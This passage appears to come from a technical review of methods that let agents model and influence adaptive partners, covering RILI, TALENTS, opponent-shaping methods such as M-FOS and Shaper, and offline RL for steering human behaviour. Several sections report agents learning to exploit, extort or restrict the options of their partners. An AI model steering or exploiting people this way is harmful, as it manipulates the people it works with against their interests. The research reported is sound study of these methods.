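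plus a term that keeps the vectors for the type and the forecast close to a standard normal distribution. The first error is small only if zⁱ captures what the partner did in the last encounter. The second is small only if the forecast captures what the partner does next, which usually requires a good estimate of the type.

The dynamics encoder receives the partner's strategies but not the robot's actions, so it could confuse partners who respond to the robot in different ways. For example, a person who picks blocks 5, 1, 5 and 1 could be copying a robot that picked 5, 1, 5 and 1, or avoiding one that picked 1, 5, 1 and 5. The method can still distinguish these cases if each strategy vector also contains some information about the robot's actions. Joint training allows this because the strategy encoder computes each vector from the full record of an encounter. Parekh and Losey report that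 leaving the robot's actions out of the dynamics encoder's input worked well in all their experiments.

The policy receives the forecast, the type and the model's uncertainty about both. Uncertainty matters because the best response can depend on how confident the forecast is. If all five blocks are equally likely, reaching for the middle one leaves the robot 1.2 places from the person's block on average, compared with 2 places for an end block. If the model assigns 70% probability to block 1 and splits the rest equally among the others, reaching for block 1 leaves an average distance of 0.75 places, compared with 1.7 for the middle block. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on reward over all encounters, as in LILI.

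### Three hundred simulated partners

Parekh and Losey tested RILI on a version of the moving-target game in which the target moved a set distance round the circle after every encounter. The distance could be up to half the circle in either direction, and after each encounter there was a 1% chance that a new distance would replace it. Each new distance counted as a new partner, so the agent met about 300 partners over 30,000 encounters. RILI eventually performed about as well as an oracle that knew the target's position, while LILI and SILI again did no better than SAC.

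The researchers then stopped all training and brought back the first five partners for 1,000 encounters each. RILI still performed close to the oracle, which they took as a sign that it remembers old partners.

Another explanation is that it had nothing to remember. These partners differ only in one number, which can be worked out from two successive positions of the target. A network that has learned to repeat the target's last move can therefore predict any of them, old or new. The targets also ignore the agent, so the agent cannot influence them in this test.

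The evidence for influence in simulation comes from a smaller set of four partner types, two of which respond to where the agent stops. After training with all four, RILI could still trap the target from LILI's original game near the top of the circle, but LILI no longer could.

Parekh and Losey's performance bound for RILI covers only new partners from the same population as the training partners, so they tested unfamiliar types separately. They asked people in an online survey how they would evade the agent, and turned the answers into four new rules for how the target moves. One target jumps opposite the agent's last stop, and another switches between the left and right sides of the circle to stay away from the agent. All four react to the agent, whereas RILI had trained only with targets that did not react to it. RILI's rewards dropped at first, then recovered to nearly the oracle's level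 over 1,000 encounters. LILI and SILI recovered only to the level of an agent without a partner model.

RILI's networks kept training during those 1,000 encounters, so the recovery involved new learning as well as inference from recent history. A game can supply that many encounters quickly, but a car that meets the same driver once every working day would need about four years.

The first version of RILI includes a shortcut for such cases, called RILI-Transfer. When a new partner arrives, the robot leaves its policy unchanged and retrains only its model of the partner. It then takes between 10 and 80 distinct movements from its experience with earlier partners, predicts the reward each would earn with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. For example, a robot that has already learned to push blocks towards a person only has to learn which arrangement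 suits the new person.

Parekh, Habibian and Losey used this shortcut in the 18-person study where the robot pushed blocks towards tower builders. RILI-Transfer reached higher rewards than SILI within 35 towers in all three groups of participants. One group was told to build from the ends of the row inwards, which none of the simulated training partners had done. However, the robot can choose only among movements it has already learned, and it ranks them by their reward in a single encounter. If it has trained only with people who build from the top down, it may have no useful movement for someone who builds from the bottom up.

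### Tag and tower building with people

In a game of tag, 22 people hid on a circle from a virtual pursuer, which caught them by stopping within half a radius of their position. The pursuer began without training and could not observe where people hid. It kept learning from one participant to the next, with no signal that the person had changed. In early trials, people had always jumped to the point opposite the pursuer, so Parekh and Losey limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more varied play. Over 15,000 rounds for each method, RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI.

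RILI also appears to have influenced where people hid. The pursuer started each round halfway between the centre and the top of the circle, so it could reach people more easily in the upper half. People who moved at random would hide there about half the time. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often against RILI than against LILI.

This evidence for influence is weaker than the number of rounds suggests. If everyone played equally often, each person played about 680 rounds per method, so the last 1,000 rounds came from only about two people. Their individual habits could explain much of the difference. The result for catches is more reliable because it covers all participants.

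In most tasks, a robot can't practise with people for thousands of rounds, so in the tower-building study it first played 10,000 rounds with simulated partners of the three kinds of builder. Then 11 people played 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI for 10 of the 11. RILI chose one of the two end blocks in 39% of rounds, and its human partners did so in 41%. LILI had mostly chosen the middle block. An end block is a poor choice for a robot that is guessing, so RILI's frequent choice of end blocks suggests that its predictions were useful.

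The one exception was a person who went through the blocks in order with LILI, as the indifferent simulated builder did, but started at the ends and moved inwards with RILI. The second pattern was missing from the robot's training.

Parekh and Losey asked participants to decide on a pattern in advance, avoid random choices and keep to the same pattern throughout. The study therefore mainly tests whether RILI can recognise a pattern and predict the next block. It provides little evidence about people who change type partway through, or about influence, since the robot cannot influence someone whose chosen pattern ignores it.

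### Following a switch

RILI is designed to learn how each type of partner reacts to the agent. A less ambitious goal is to detect quickly that a partner has changed, whatever the reason. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, a method that does this within a single game of Overcooked, a cooking game.

TALENTS learns its clusters of latent strategies from games between artificial players, using 50 steps of a player's behaviour to predict the next 50 actions. One kitchen layout had 11 clusters. The ego agent trains with simulated partners from each cluster and receives the cluster's label, so it can learn a separate response to each. The clusters describe how a partner is playing now but contain no rule for how the partner's strategy will change, so they are not adaptation types.

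With a new partner there is no label, so TALENTS estimates the cluster with the fixed-share algorithm. Each cluster c has a weight w_c, the weights add up to 1, and the agent plays its response to the cluster with the largest weight. After each action a by the partner, the algorithm makes two changes:

w̃_c ∝ w_c P(a | c)^η

w′_c = (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

P(a | c) is the probability of the action under cluster c, and K is the number of clusters. The first step increases the weights of clusters that predicted the action well and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, this step is Bayes' rule, and a smaller η makes each action change the weights less. The second step takes a fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among all the clusters. TALENTS uses η = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

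Suppose there are only two clusters, one for partners who mostly chop ingredients and one for partners who mostly wash plates, each with a weight of 0.5. The partner chops something, which has a probability of 0.8 under the chopping cluster and 0.4 under the washing cluster. The first step changes the weights to 0.535 and 0.465, and sharing brings them back to 0.521 and 0.479. If the partner keeps chopping, the chopping cluster's weight levels off at 0.551. When the partner then starts washing plates, the two probabilities are reversed. The chopping cluster's weight falls to 0.510 after one action and 0.485 after the second, so the agent then changes its response.

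Without the sharing step, old evidence would keep accumulating. After 50 chopping actions, the odds in favour of the chopping cluster would be about 1,000 to 1, and it would take 50 washing actions to make them even. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without sharing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half. The drawback of fast switching is that two uncharacteristic actions in a row are enough to change the agent's response in the example.

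The researchers also recruited 119 people online, who each played a four-minute game with TALENTS and with each of two other agents. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others, although TALENTS had trained without any human data. One of the other agents had trained with a varied population of artificial partners, and people rated TALENTS above this agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. The third agent had trained with partners from a similar generative model but didn't sort them into clusters. No one played with the version of TALENTS that lacks sharing, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from following people's switches and how much from having a separate response to each cluster.

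Fixed share uses a simple formula to set how quickly it forgets, while other recent methods learn this from data. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which adapts to a partner without retraining by taking earlier games with that partner as input. In one Overcooked test, the researchers suddenly replaced its partner with one that had a different preference, such as standing still instead of moving about. CooT needed 3.67 games on average, and never more than six, to reach its usual score with the new partner.

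A robot arm working beside someone may have to respond much faster than that. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) describes a network that estimates the partner's current behaviour and next action, along with the probability that the partner is switching behaviour. The paper contrasts this with Bayesian changepoint detection, which tracks a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. That technique is good at detecting that a change has occurred, but the researchers argue that it isn't designed to warn a robot's controller quickly.

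### When the agent causes the switch

A method can detect every switch quickly without modeling what causes them. For example, the sharing step in the fixed-share algorithm gives each cluster the same α/K regardless of what the ego agent has just done.

Knowing what causes a partner to change matters when the agent itself provokes the change. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, simulate a driver who becomes aggressive if an autonomous car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. Only a crash makes this driver defensive again. A car that tracks the driver's behavior without predicting what changes it will keep merging as long as the driver yields, and will lose the driver's cooperation after the fourth merge. Even if it detects the change immediately, it will be too late to prevent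 it. A car that knew the cause could keep the driver defensive by merging in every other encounter, which is never more than three in six.

RILI would also have trouble with this driver. It can represent partners who react to the agent, but it uses only the last four encounters and treats changes of type as random. With a longer history, it might treat the driver's whole pattern as one type whose rule includes the number of recent merges. Whether a change counts as one of strategy or of type therefore depends partly on how much history the model uses.

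Sagheb and colleagues instead let the type change in response to the agent. Written for whole encounters, their model is

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ, pⁱ)

pⁱ⁺¹ ~ h(· | pⁱ, τⁱ)

where h describes how experience changes the partner's type. RILI has no counterpart to h.

Their first study suggests that people do change how they react. Over 36 encounters, forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator shared the road with a car whose planner assumed drivers always respond the same way. The car slowed people down at first, but by the end the online participants were passing it more often, and those in the simulator were getting further along the road.

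Sagheb and colleagues then compared a planner based on the two-level model with a latent-strategy method based on RILI. They simulated 50 partners for 100 encounters each in three tasks: the circle game, driving and a robot arm. The planner influenced its partners more often in all three. When the partners changed their rules, the latent-strategy method had to relearn how they responded.

To gain this advantage, the planner needs a model of how types change, which it uses to simulate possible futures. In a separate highway simulation, for example, it considered two possible types: drivers who act first and drivers who respond to the car. These results show the benefit of modelling changes of type, but they don't show that an agent can learn h from data without such prior structure.

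In one study, 20 people each drove alongside the car for 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three controllers. The two-level planner limited people's progress more than a planner that assumed fixed reactions, with or without random noise added to its actions. People also found the two-level planner harder to predict. The study did not include a latent-strategy method, so the comparison with RILI used only simulated partners.

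Mun and colleagues make the two-level approach fast enough for a moving car. Their controller keeps 20 guesses about the driver's slowly changing belief that the robot will yield and, for each of these, 50 guesses about the driver's current strategy. After each observation, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit what it observed. To plan, it predicts ahead from only the average guess, which keeps the time per step to about 0.11 seconds.

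In the study with 30 drivers, the estimated belief was close to the reference values, with an average squared error between 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But nobody can observe a driver's belief, so the researchers calculated the reference values by fitting a model to the recorded drives. That model used the same assumptions as the controller about how belief shapes strategy. If those assumptions are wrong, both the estimates and the reference values could be wrong while the error between them stays small.

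## Training against many learning partners

Sagheb, Mun and their colleagues' planners could anticipate changes in how a driver reacts because the researchers had specified how those changes happen. An agent can also learn to anticipate such changes from experience if it trains with partners who are themselves learning. In each trial, it plays many encounters with a new partner, who updates its behaviour along the way. The agent's reward is the total over the trial, so training favours behaviour that leads the partner to learn in ways that benefit the agent. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an agent trains across many tasks or partners so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The training partners are programs because the agent needs thousands of complete learning histories.

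### The meta-game

Researchers describe such a trial as a meta-game, in which each step is a full encounter. In the version that Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) set out in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, xⁱ is the ego agent's policy in encounter i and yⁱ is the partner's. The state of the meta-game is the pair of policies from the last encounter. A move is the choice of the ego agent's next policy, and the reward V(xⁱ, yⁱ) is what the ego agent earns in the encounter. The partner then updates its policy by some function U, so that yⁱ⁺¹ = U(xⁱ, yⁱ). The agent learns a meta-policy μ, which picks each new policy, to

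maximise E[ Σᵢ V(xⁱ, yⁱ) ], where xⁱ⁺¹ ~ μ(· | xⁱ, yⁱ)

U is the partner's adaptation dynamics, with a policy in place of a latent strategy. It is part of the environment in the meta-game, and the agent can learn to use it without a formula, just as a robot can learn to walk without a formula for gravity. The partner changes within a trial, but U stays the same across trials, so ordinary reinforcement learning can treat the meta-game as a single fixed task.

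### Shaping a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. With the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, mutual cooperation earns −1 each and mutual defection −2 each. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p in every round, and the ego agent cooperates in a share q of the rounds. Over a long encounter, the average payoffs per round are

ego agent: −2 + 2p − q

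partner: −2 + 2q − p

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. If q does not depend on what the partner does, the partner earns more by lowering p, so a naive learner drifts towards defection. If the ego agent instead plays tit-for-tat, it copies the partner's last move, which makes q equal to p. The partner's payoff is then −2 + p, so the same naive learner drifts towards cooperation.

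Suppose p starts at 0.4 and the partner takes a gradient step of size 0.2 after each encounter. Then p falls by 0.2 after an encounter in which the ego agent always defects and rises by 0.2 after one in which it plays tit-for-tat, but always stays between 0 and 1. The table shows the ego agent's payoff per round in each of ten encounters under three plans.

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
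|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −18.8 |
| Always tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −11.2 |
| Tit-for-tat three times, then alternate with defection | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −7.8 |

Defection gives the highest reward in the first encounter, so a greedy agent would choose it, but defection gives the lowest total. Under the alternating plan, the ego agent raises p to 1, exploits the partner for one encounter, and returns to tit-for-tat before the partner has unlearned much. While alternating, the ego agent averages −0.6 per round. The partner averages −2.1, worse than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting, because each of its steps responds to a policy that the ego agent has just abandoned.

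LOLA would differentiate through the partner's next step. An agent in the meta-game can find the alternating plan by trying different behaviour in different trials and reinforcing whatever led to a high total. It needs a rough estimate of p, which it can get from how often the partner cooperated.

### Using the partner's gradient

Methods for the meta-game differ in how much they assume about the partner. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which assumes the most. Both players take policy-gradient steps after each batch of games, and the ego agent has access to the partner's parameters during training. The ego agent learns a starting policy to maximise its total return over the updates that follow.

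The gradient of this objective has three parts: the starting policy's effect on immediate reward, on the agent's own later policies, and on the partner's later policies. An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the third part.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why the omission matters. The ego agent picks a number x and earns xy, while the partner picks y and earns −xy. Each takes one gradient step before returns are measured. If the step size is 0.5 and the partner starts at y = 1, the updated numbers are x + 0.5 and 1 − 0.5x. The ego agent's return is their product, which reaches its maximum of 0.78 at x = 0.75. Meta-PG treats the partner's updated number as fixed, so it keeps raising x for as long as that number is positive. It stops at x = 2, where the return is 0, compared with 0.5 at x = 0.

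In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues trained the agent with partners that started either mostly cooperative or mostly defecting. Meta-MAPG earned a total of 13.77 over the series of updates, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. It learned to cooperate at first and take advantage of the partner later. In rock-paper-scissors, it learned to lose slightly at the start and win more afterwards. Its advantage over Meta-PG shrank when it had to estimate the partner's parameters from behaviour, as it would have to with a person.

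Meta-MAPG had no clear advantage in a cooperative task where two agents controlled the front and back legs of a simulated running robot. Both agents received the same reward, so the partner's learning already served the ego agent's interests, and the ego agent had less to gain by influencing it.

### Inferring how the partner's policy changes

FURTHER, the average-reward method that led a stubborn partner to switch to Bach, needs neither the partner's parameters nor the assumption of gradient steps. Kim and colleagues let the agent observe the partner's actions and infer a latent strategy from them. Unlike LILI's, the encoder takes the previous latent strategy as well as the latest step of play, and estimates the next strategy. The decoder has to predict the partner's actions from it. The policy then learns to

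maximise lim_{T→∞} (1/T) E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps.

This approach still assumes that partners' policies eventually settle into a fixed point or a repeating pattern, because the objective depends only on what happens in the long run. Training also penalises large jumps between successive estimates of the latent strategy, which suits a program that learns in small steps better than a driver who suddenly loses patience.

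The objective also does not account for how quickly the partner converges, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, although in practice their algorithm favours paths with smaller losses. Slow convergence is a particular drawback for work with people, because a person would probably leave during a thousand bad rounds that a program would complete.

In simulated sumo, FURTHER beat LILI and also won 63.9% of its bouts against an agent that ignored its opponent's learning. In a battle between two teams of 25, a version of FURTHER that predicts the average behaviour of nearby agents also did better than the equivalent version of LILI.

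### Shaping with generic trial and error

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), optimises the meta-game directly. It treats the partner's update as a black box and improves the meta-policy with general-purpose algorithms. In prisoner's dilemma trials of 100 updates each, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Against the same learner, LOLA averaged only −1.30 to the learner's −1.52, even though it had an exact formula for the learner's next update. Lu and colleagues suggest that LOLA fell behind because it looks only one update ahead.

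M-FOS's play resembled the alternating plan in the table. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between defection and something close to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but gives most of the gain to the player using it.

M-FOS is "model-free" in that it doesn't model the partner's update, but in the matrix games it receives both players' policy parameters as input. The published scores also come from the better of two optimisation algorithms. M-FOS scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09 when trained with a genetic algorithm, but only broke even (−1.03 to −1.02) when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so training can miss an available way to exploit a partner.

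M-FOS agents can also learn to cooperate with each other. Lu and colleagues first trained the agents with naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up playing mostly tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS usually exploits partners when it trains with naive learners and reciprocates when it trains with other M-FOS agents.

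*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS into a method called Shaper. M-FOS needs one policy to choose how to play the next encounter and another to play it, whereas Shaper uses a single recurrent network. The network's memory carries over between encounters and resets at the start of each trial, so it can hold both the partner's recent moves and how those moves have been changing. As in M-FOS, training maximises total reward over the trial, but it relies only on observed play.

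In a prisoner's dilemma with long encounters, Shaper averaged −0.1 while its naive-learner partner averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its partner −2.3. The results were less one-sided in a grid-world version, where players gather "cooperate" and "defect" coins that set how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Shaper earned 22.4 per encounter and its partner 21.5, while two naive learners earned 5.6 each. Shaper picked up almost all the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins. Its partner was left with cooperate coins, got some reward for using them, and came to prefer them. Shaper thus influenced its partner by limiting its options, which a person might object to.

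Khan and colleagues also found a problem with the Coin Game, the larger game in which Lu and colleagues had tested M-FOS. A skilled agent could grab every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner learned very little. A high score in this game may therefore reflect a partner who never had the chance to learn.

### Many games, one update

Learning programs usually play a batch of games in parallel and update once from all of them, which makes an agent's influence on its partner's learning hard to detect. Suppose a partner learns from 100 games at a time. If the ego agent defects once, it gains 1 point in that game, and the partner's update shifts slightly towards defection. The ego agent then scores 0.02 points less in each of the 100 games that follow, so it loses 2 points in total to gain 1. But an agent that follows each game separately measures a gain of 1 and a loss of only 0.02,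 so it learns to defect.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a gradient that counts the whole effect. With B games in the batch, their method, COALA-PG, credits an action in game b with

(1/B) [ R_b(rest of this encounter) + Σ_c R_c(later encounters) ]

where R_b is the ego agent's reward in game b and the sum runs over all B games. In the example, the credit is (1 − 2)/100, which is negative, as it should be. The method then adds these small contributions over the batch instead of averaging them, since an average would make the signal vanish as batches grow.

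Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current encounter and can lose the signal about shaping. COALA-PG outperformed earlier model-free methods and also reached cooperation in a harder social dilemma, where cooperating takes a coordinated sequence of actions. The ego agent doesn't need access to its partner's policy or learning rule, but it is still trained to shape only naive learners.

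### Partners that learn to adapt

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the hand-written learner from training. Its agents are sequence models, networks that take the whole history of a game as input and can adjust their play as the history grows, without changing their weights. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

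The agents learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under two training algorithms. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages. An agent that trained only with fixed strategies learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best response. This made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort cooperation from it. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Adaptation within a game played the role that gradient steps play for a naive learner.

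The agents learned how to adapt during a game from the pool of fixed strategies, so the designer's assumptions now enter through that pool instead of through a hand-written update rule. A different pool could produce partners that adapt differently, and the cooperation depends on partners that can be extorted.

### The update rule inside the simulator

Lu and colleagues present M-FOS as a method that requires no model of the partner's learning algorithm. The agent's own calculations don't use one, but the simulator needs a rule for the partner's next policy to produce a learning history. In most of this work, that rule is a naive gradient step. The designer therefore still assumes how partners learn, but builds that assumption into the training partners instead of the agent's formula, much as RILI's assumption depended on its simulated builders.

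Suppose the partner in the earlier example learns exactly like the naive learner until the ego agent exploits it, and then defects for good. The first three encounters go as before, but the alternating plan then earns 0 in the fourth and −2 in each of the remaining six. Its total is −16.2, while constant tit-for-tat still scores −11.2. An agent that had trained only with naive learners would have no reason to expect this change. One that had trained with both kinds of partner could weigh the risk. Of these two plans, alternating is better on average only if fewer than about 40% of partners respond to exploitation this way.

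Tests with unfamiliar learners are rare, and their results are mixed. Khan and colleagues had one partner stop learning after two encounters, which never happened in training. Shaper detected the change and exploited the frozen policy, scoring −0.8 on average, while a version without memory between encounters scored −1.25. But when Shaper met M-FOS in the grid-world game, Shaper scored only 7.3 and M-FOS 5.1, close to the 5.6 that two naive learners score. Both had trained with naive learners and now faced a partner that adapted through memory. Two copies of Shaper scored 16.5 each.

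Kim and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG with partners whose starting policies came from outside the training range. Its total fell from 13.77 to 11.12 but stayed above Meta-PG's 7.60. These partners still took the same kind of gradient step as the ones in training.

Training with a wider range of partners should help, but it has a limit. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of adaptation to prepare for.

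### Adaptive stand-ins for people

Biswas and colleagues train agents for people who reason about their partner to a limited depth. They model the interaction as an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which the hidden state includes a model of the partner, which can in turn include a model of the agent. They can't feasibly solve this exactly, so they approximate a solution by training agents in levels.

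The task is a version of Overcooked in which two cooks have to agree, without speaking, on one of three salads. Each cook can reach only half the ingredients. Level 0 consists of three scripted cooks, each of which always makes the same salad. Level-1 agents train with all three and learn to work out which salad their partner is making. The researchers then freeze these agents, which serve as models of adaptive people, and train the robot's level-2 policy with a set of them.

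Level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a salad after the scripted cook in 85.5% of encounters. The level-2 agent learned to take the lead with partners who wait, committing first in 79.6% of encounters. Agents that had trained only with scripted cooks committed first less than half the time, which often led to deadlock.

The first report of the method, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), is an AAMAS extended abstract. It gives a success rate of 90% with eight unseen adaptive partners, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method. The longer *NestRL* paper reports 82% with ten unseen partners, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with scripted cooks. The choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the design of the network, since other networks also improved when their training partners changed.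 LILI went from 44% to 68%, though unevenly across partners, and one recurrent network went from 35% to 92%.

Freezing the lower level also prevents agents from developing conventions that work only with their training partner. When Biswas and colleagues let pairs of agents learn together instead, the agents succeeded every time with their own training partner but only 18.75% of the time with others. However, the unseen partners in all these tests came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different random seeds.

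In a harder version, each partner could make only two of six salads, and the agent had to find out which. It learned to pick up an ingredient, hold it and wait for a reaction. Partners responded after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they couldn't. The agent succeeded in 77% of encounters, compared with at most 41% for methods that had trained with scripted cooks. Most of its success came from choosing a suitable first ingredient, which it did in 87% of encounters. It recovered poorly from mistakes. After an unsuitable first ingredient, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of those encounters succeeded.

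Language models offer a way to adapt without any training partners. Biswas and colleagues used GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model, as the ego agent through a framework called ProAgent. At each decision, the model received a description of the kitchen and a summary of earlier encounters with the same partner. It wrote a short analysis, a prediction of the partner's intentions and a plan, all of which it could revise as play continued. The researchers had it choose among commands such as "chop" and "deliver" because the models they tried often failed at basic tasks when they had to control every movement.

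This agent succeeded every time with scripted cooks and 89% of the time with adaptive partners who could make any salad, compared with 82% for the level-2 agent. With partners who could make only some salads, it succeeded only 33% of the time, but it did learn about them, as its success rate rose from 16% in the first encounter with a partner to 46% in the fifth. Its written predictions are easier for a person to inspect than a latent vector, but the study measured task success, not whether the predictions were right.

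The main evidence with people comes from the same paper. Twenty-five participants recruited online each played ten short encounters with the level-2 agent and ten with PACE. PACE learns to identify its partner and had trained with scripted cooks. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of encounters with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over each set of five encounters with the level-2 agent and stayed flat with PACE. Participants also rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive, giving it 4.4 out of 7 and PACE 2.6.

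PACE reached 83% with simulated adaptive partners once it had trained with such partners, so a version with that training would have been a closer rival. The study also can't show whether the agent adapts to people or leads in a way they find easy to follow. Participants had a reason to follow, since they earned a bonus for a set of five successful deliveries and nothing for getting a particular salad. Published tests of Meta-MAPG, FURTHER, M-FOS and Shaper have paired them only with other programs, and their most striking results come from exploiting partners, which people may resent or learn to resist.

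## Learning to influence people from recorded human play

Training an agent against learning partners takes too many encounters to use people as the partners. Trial and error on people can also be unsafe, because an untrained agent will sometimes do the wrong thing. Programs can replace people, but someone has to write them. Writing them is especially hard when the agent's job is to help people who make mistakes, because no designer can list every bias or gap in knowledge that causes those mistakes.

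Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to steer a partner towards better choices using only records of people playing with each other. They used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise reward from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trials.

Researchers can also use such records to build a better simulator. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a generative model of partners to between 20 and 50 human games of Overcooked, then trains an agent with partners drawn from the model. That agent can practise as much as needed, but only with imitations of people. An offline agent learns only from what real people did, so it has to estimate the value of actions that nobody in the records tried.

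### Why untried actions look too good

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. For each recorded step, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The target depends on the network's own estimates for s′, including those for actions that nobody took there. Suppose five untried actions are each worth 1, and the errors in their estimates spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest of the five estimates will then be about 1.33 on average, and training passes the excess back to earlier states.

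Unlike an agent that can act while it learns, an offline agent can't try an action and lower its estimate if the action earns less than expected. It therefore tends to favour actions whose value it has overestimated. The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets or creates.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to prevent this. In the version that Hong and colleagues use, training looks for the function Q that would

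minimise E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] + α E[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The averages run over the recorded steps, the sum runs over all actions available in s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the highest value in that state, so the penalty is large when another action has a higher value than the recorded one. With two actions, the penalty is 2.13 if the recorded action has a value of 1 and the other a value of 3, and 0.13 if the values are swapped. Training therefore lowers high values that the record doesn't support, while the first term keeps the values of recorded actions close to the evidence.

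Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the value their method assigns to its policy is very likely to be no higher than the true value. The proof assumes that every action has a nonzero probability in each recorded state. It covers only recorded states, and they note that the policy may reach others once it starts acting. An agent that influences people is particularly likely to reach unrecorded states, because it tries to get people to behave differently.

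Too strong a penalty makes the agent reject good actions as well. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excess pessimism by using several consecutive recorded steps for each target instead of one. But *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) points out that conservative training has no evidence for giving a useful action a high value if that action is missing from the records around a decision.

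### Joining two records

An offline agent can still combine parts of different records to discover a strategy that nobody in them used. This is called stitching. Hong and colleagues explain it with two cooks in Overcooked. In one record, a cook who is holding a plate decides to fetch onions and puts the plate down on a counter. In another, a cook finds a plate nearby, picks it up and abandons their earlier plan. An agent can infer from the two records that leaving a plate within reach may get its partner to plate the soup.

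Suppose a soup earns 1 point, or 2 if the partner delivers it, and γ is 0.9. In the first record, the cook puts the plate down beside the partner, then picks it up again and earns nothing. In the second, a plate is already beside the partner. The cook goes to fetch onions, the partner picks up the plate, and one step later the partner delivers a soup for 2 points.

Q-learning works backwards from the reward. Once the partner is holding the plate, the value is 2. Fetching onions while the plate lies beside the partner is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the first record, putting the plate down leads to this situation, so putting it down is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. A cook who keeps the plate and delivers the soup alone earns at most 1. So the agent learns to put the plate down and leave, although neither record contains the whole plan.

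An agent trained by imitation would miss this plan. It would pick the plate up again if it copied the first record, and it would learn nothing from that record if it copied only the most successful ones, since the first earned no reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in the Decision Transformer, a network that imitates recorded sequences with a given total reward. If no record contains the full combination, the model may not reliably produce it.

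Stitching works only if both records pass through the same state, or through states that look alike to the network. Hong and colleagues made such matches easier by describing each moment of the game with 64 numbers, such as the distance to the partner and to the nearest plate. These numbers don't include the partner's intentions. If the partner in the first record wanted only to fetch onions, while the one in the second already meant to deliver the soup, the stitched plan relies on a reaction the first partner would not have had.

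The method also has no separate model of how the partner changes. LILI at least forecasts the partner's strategy, whereas here the partner's reactions are part of the values. A designer who sees that putting the plate down has a value of 1.62 can't tell from this number that the plan depends on the partner picking it up.

### Two kitchens with new rewards

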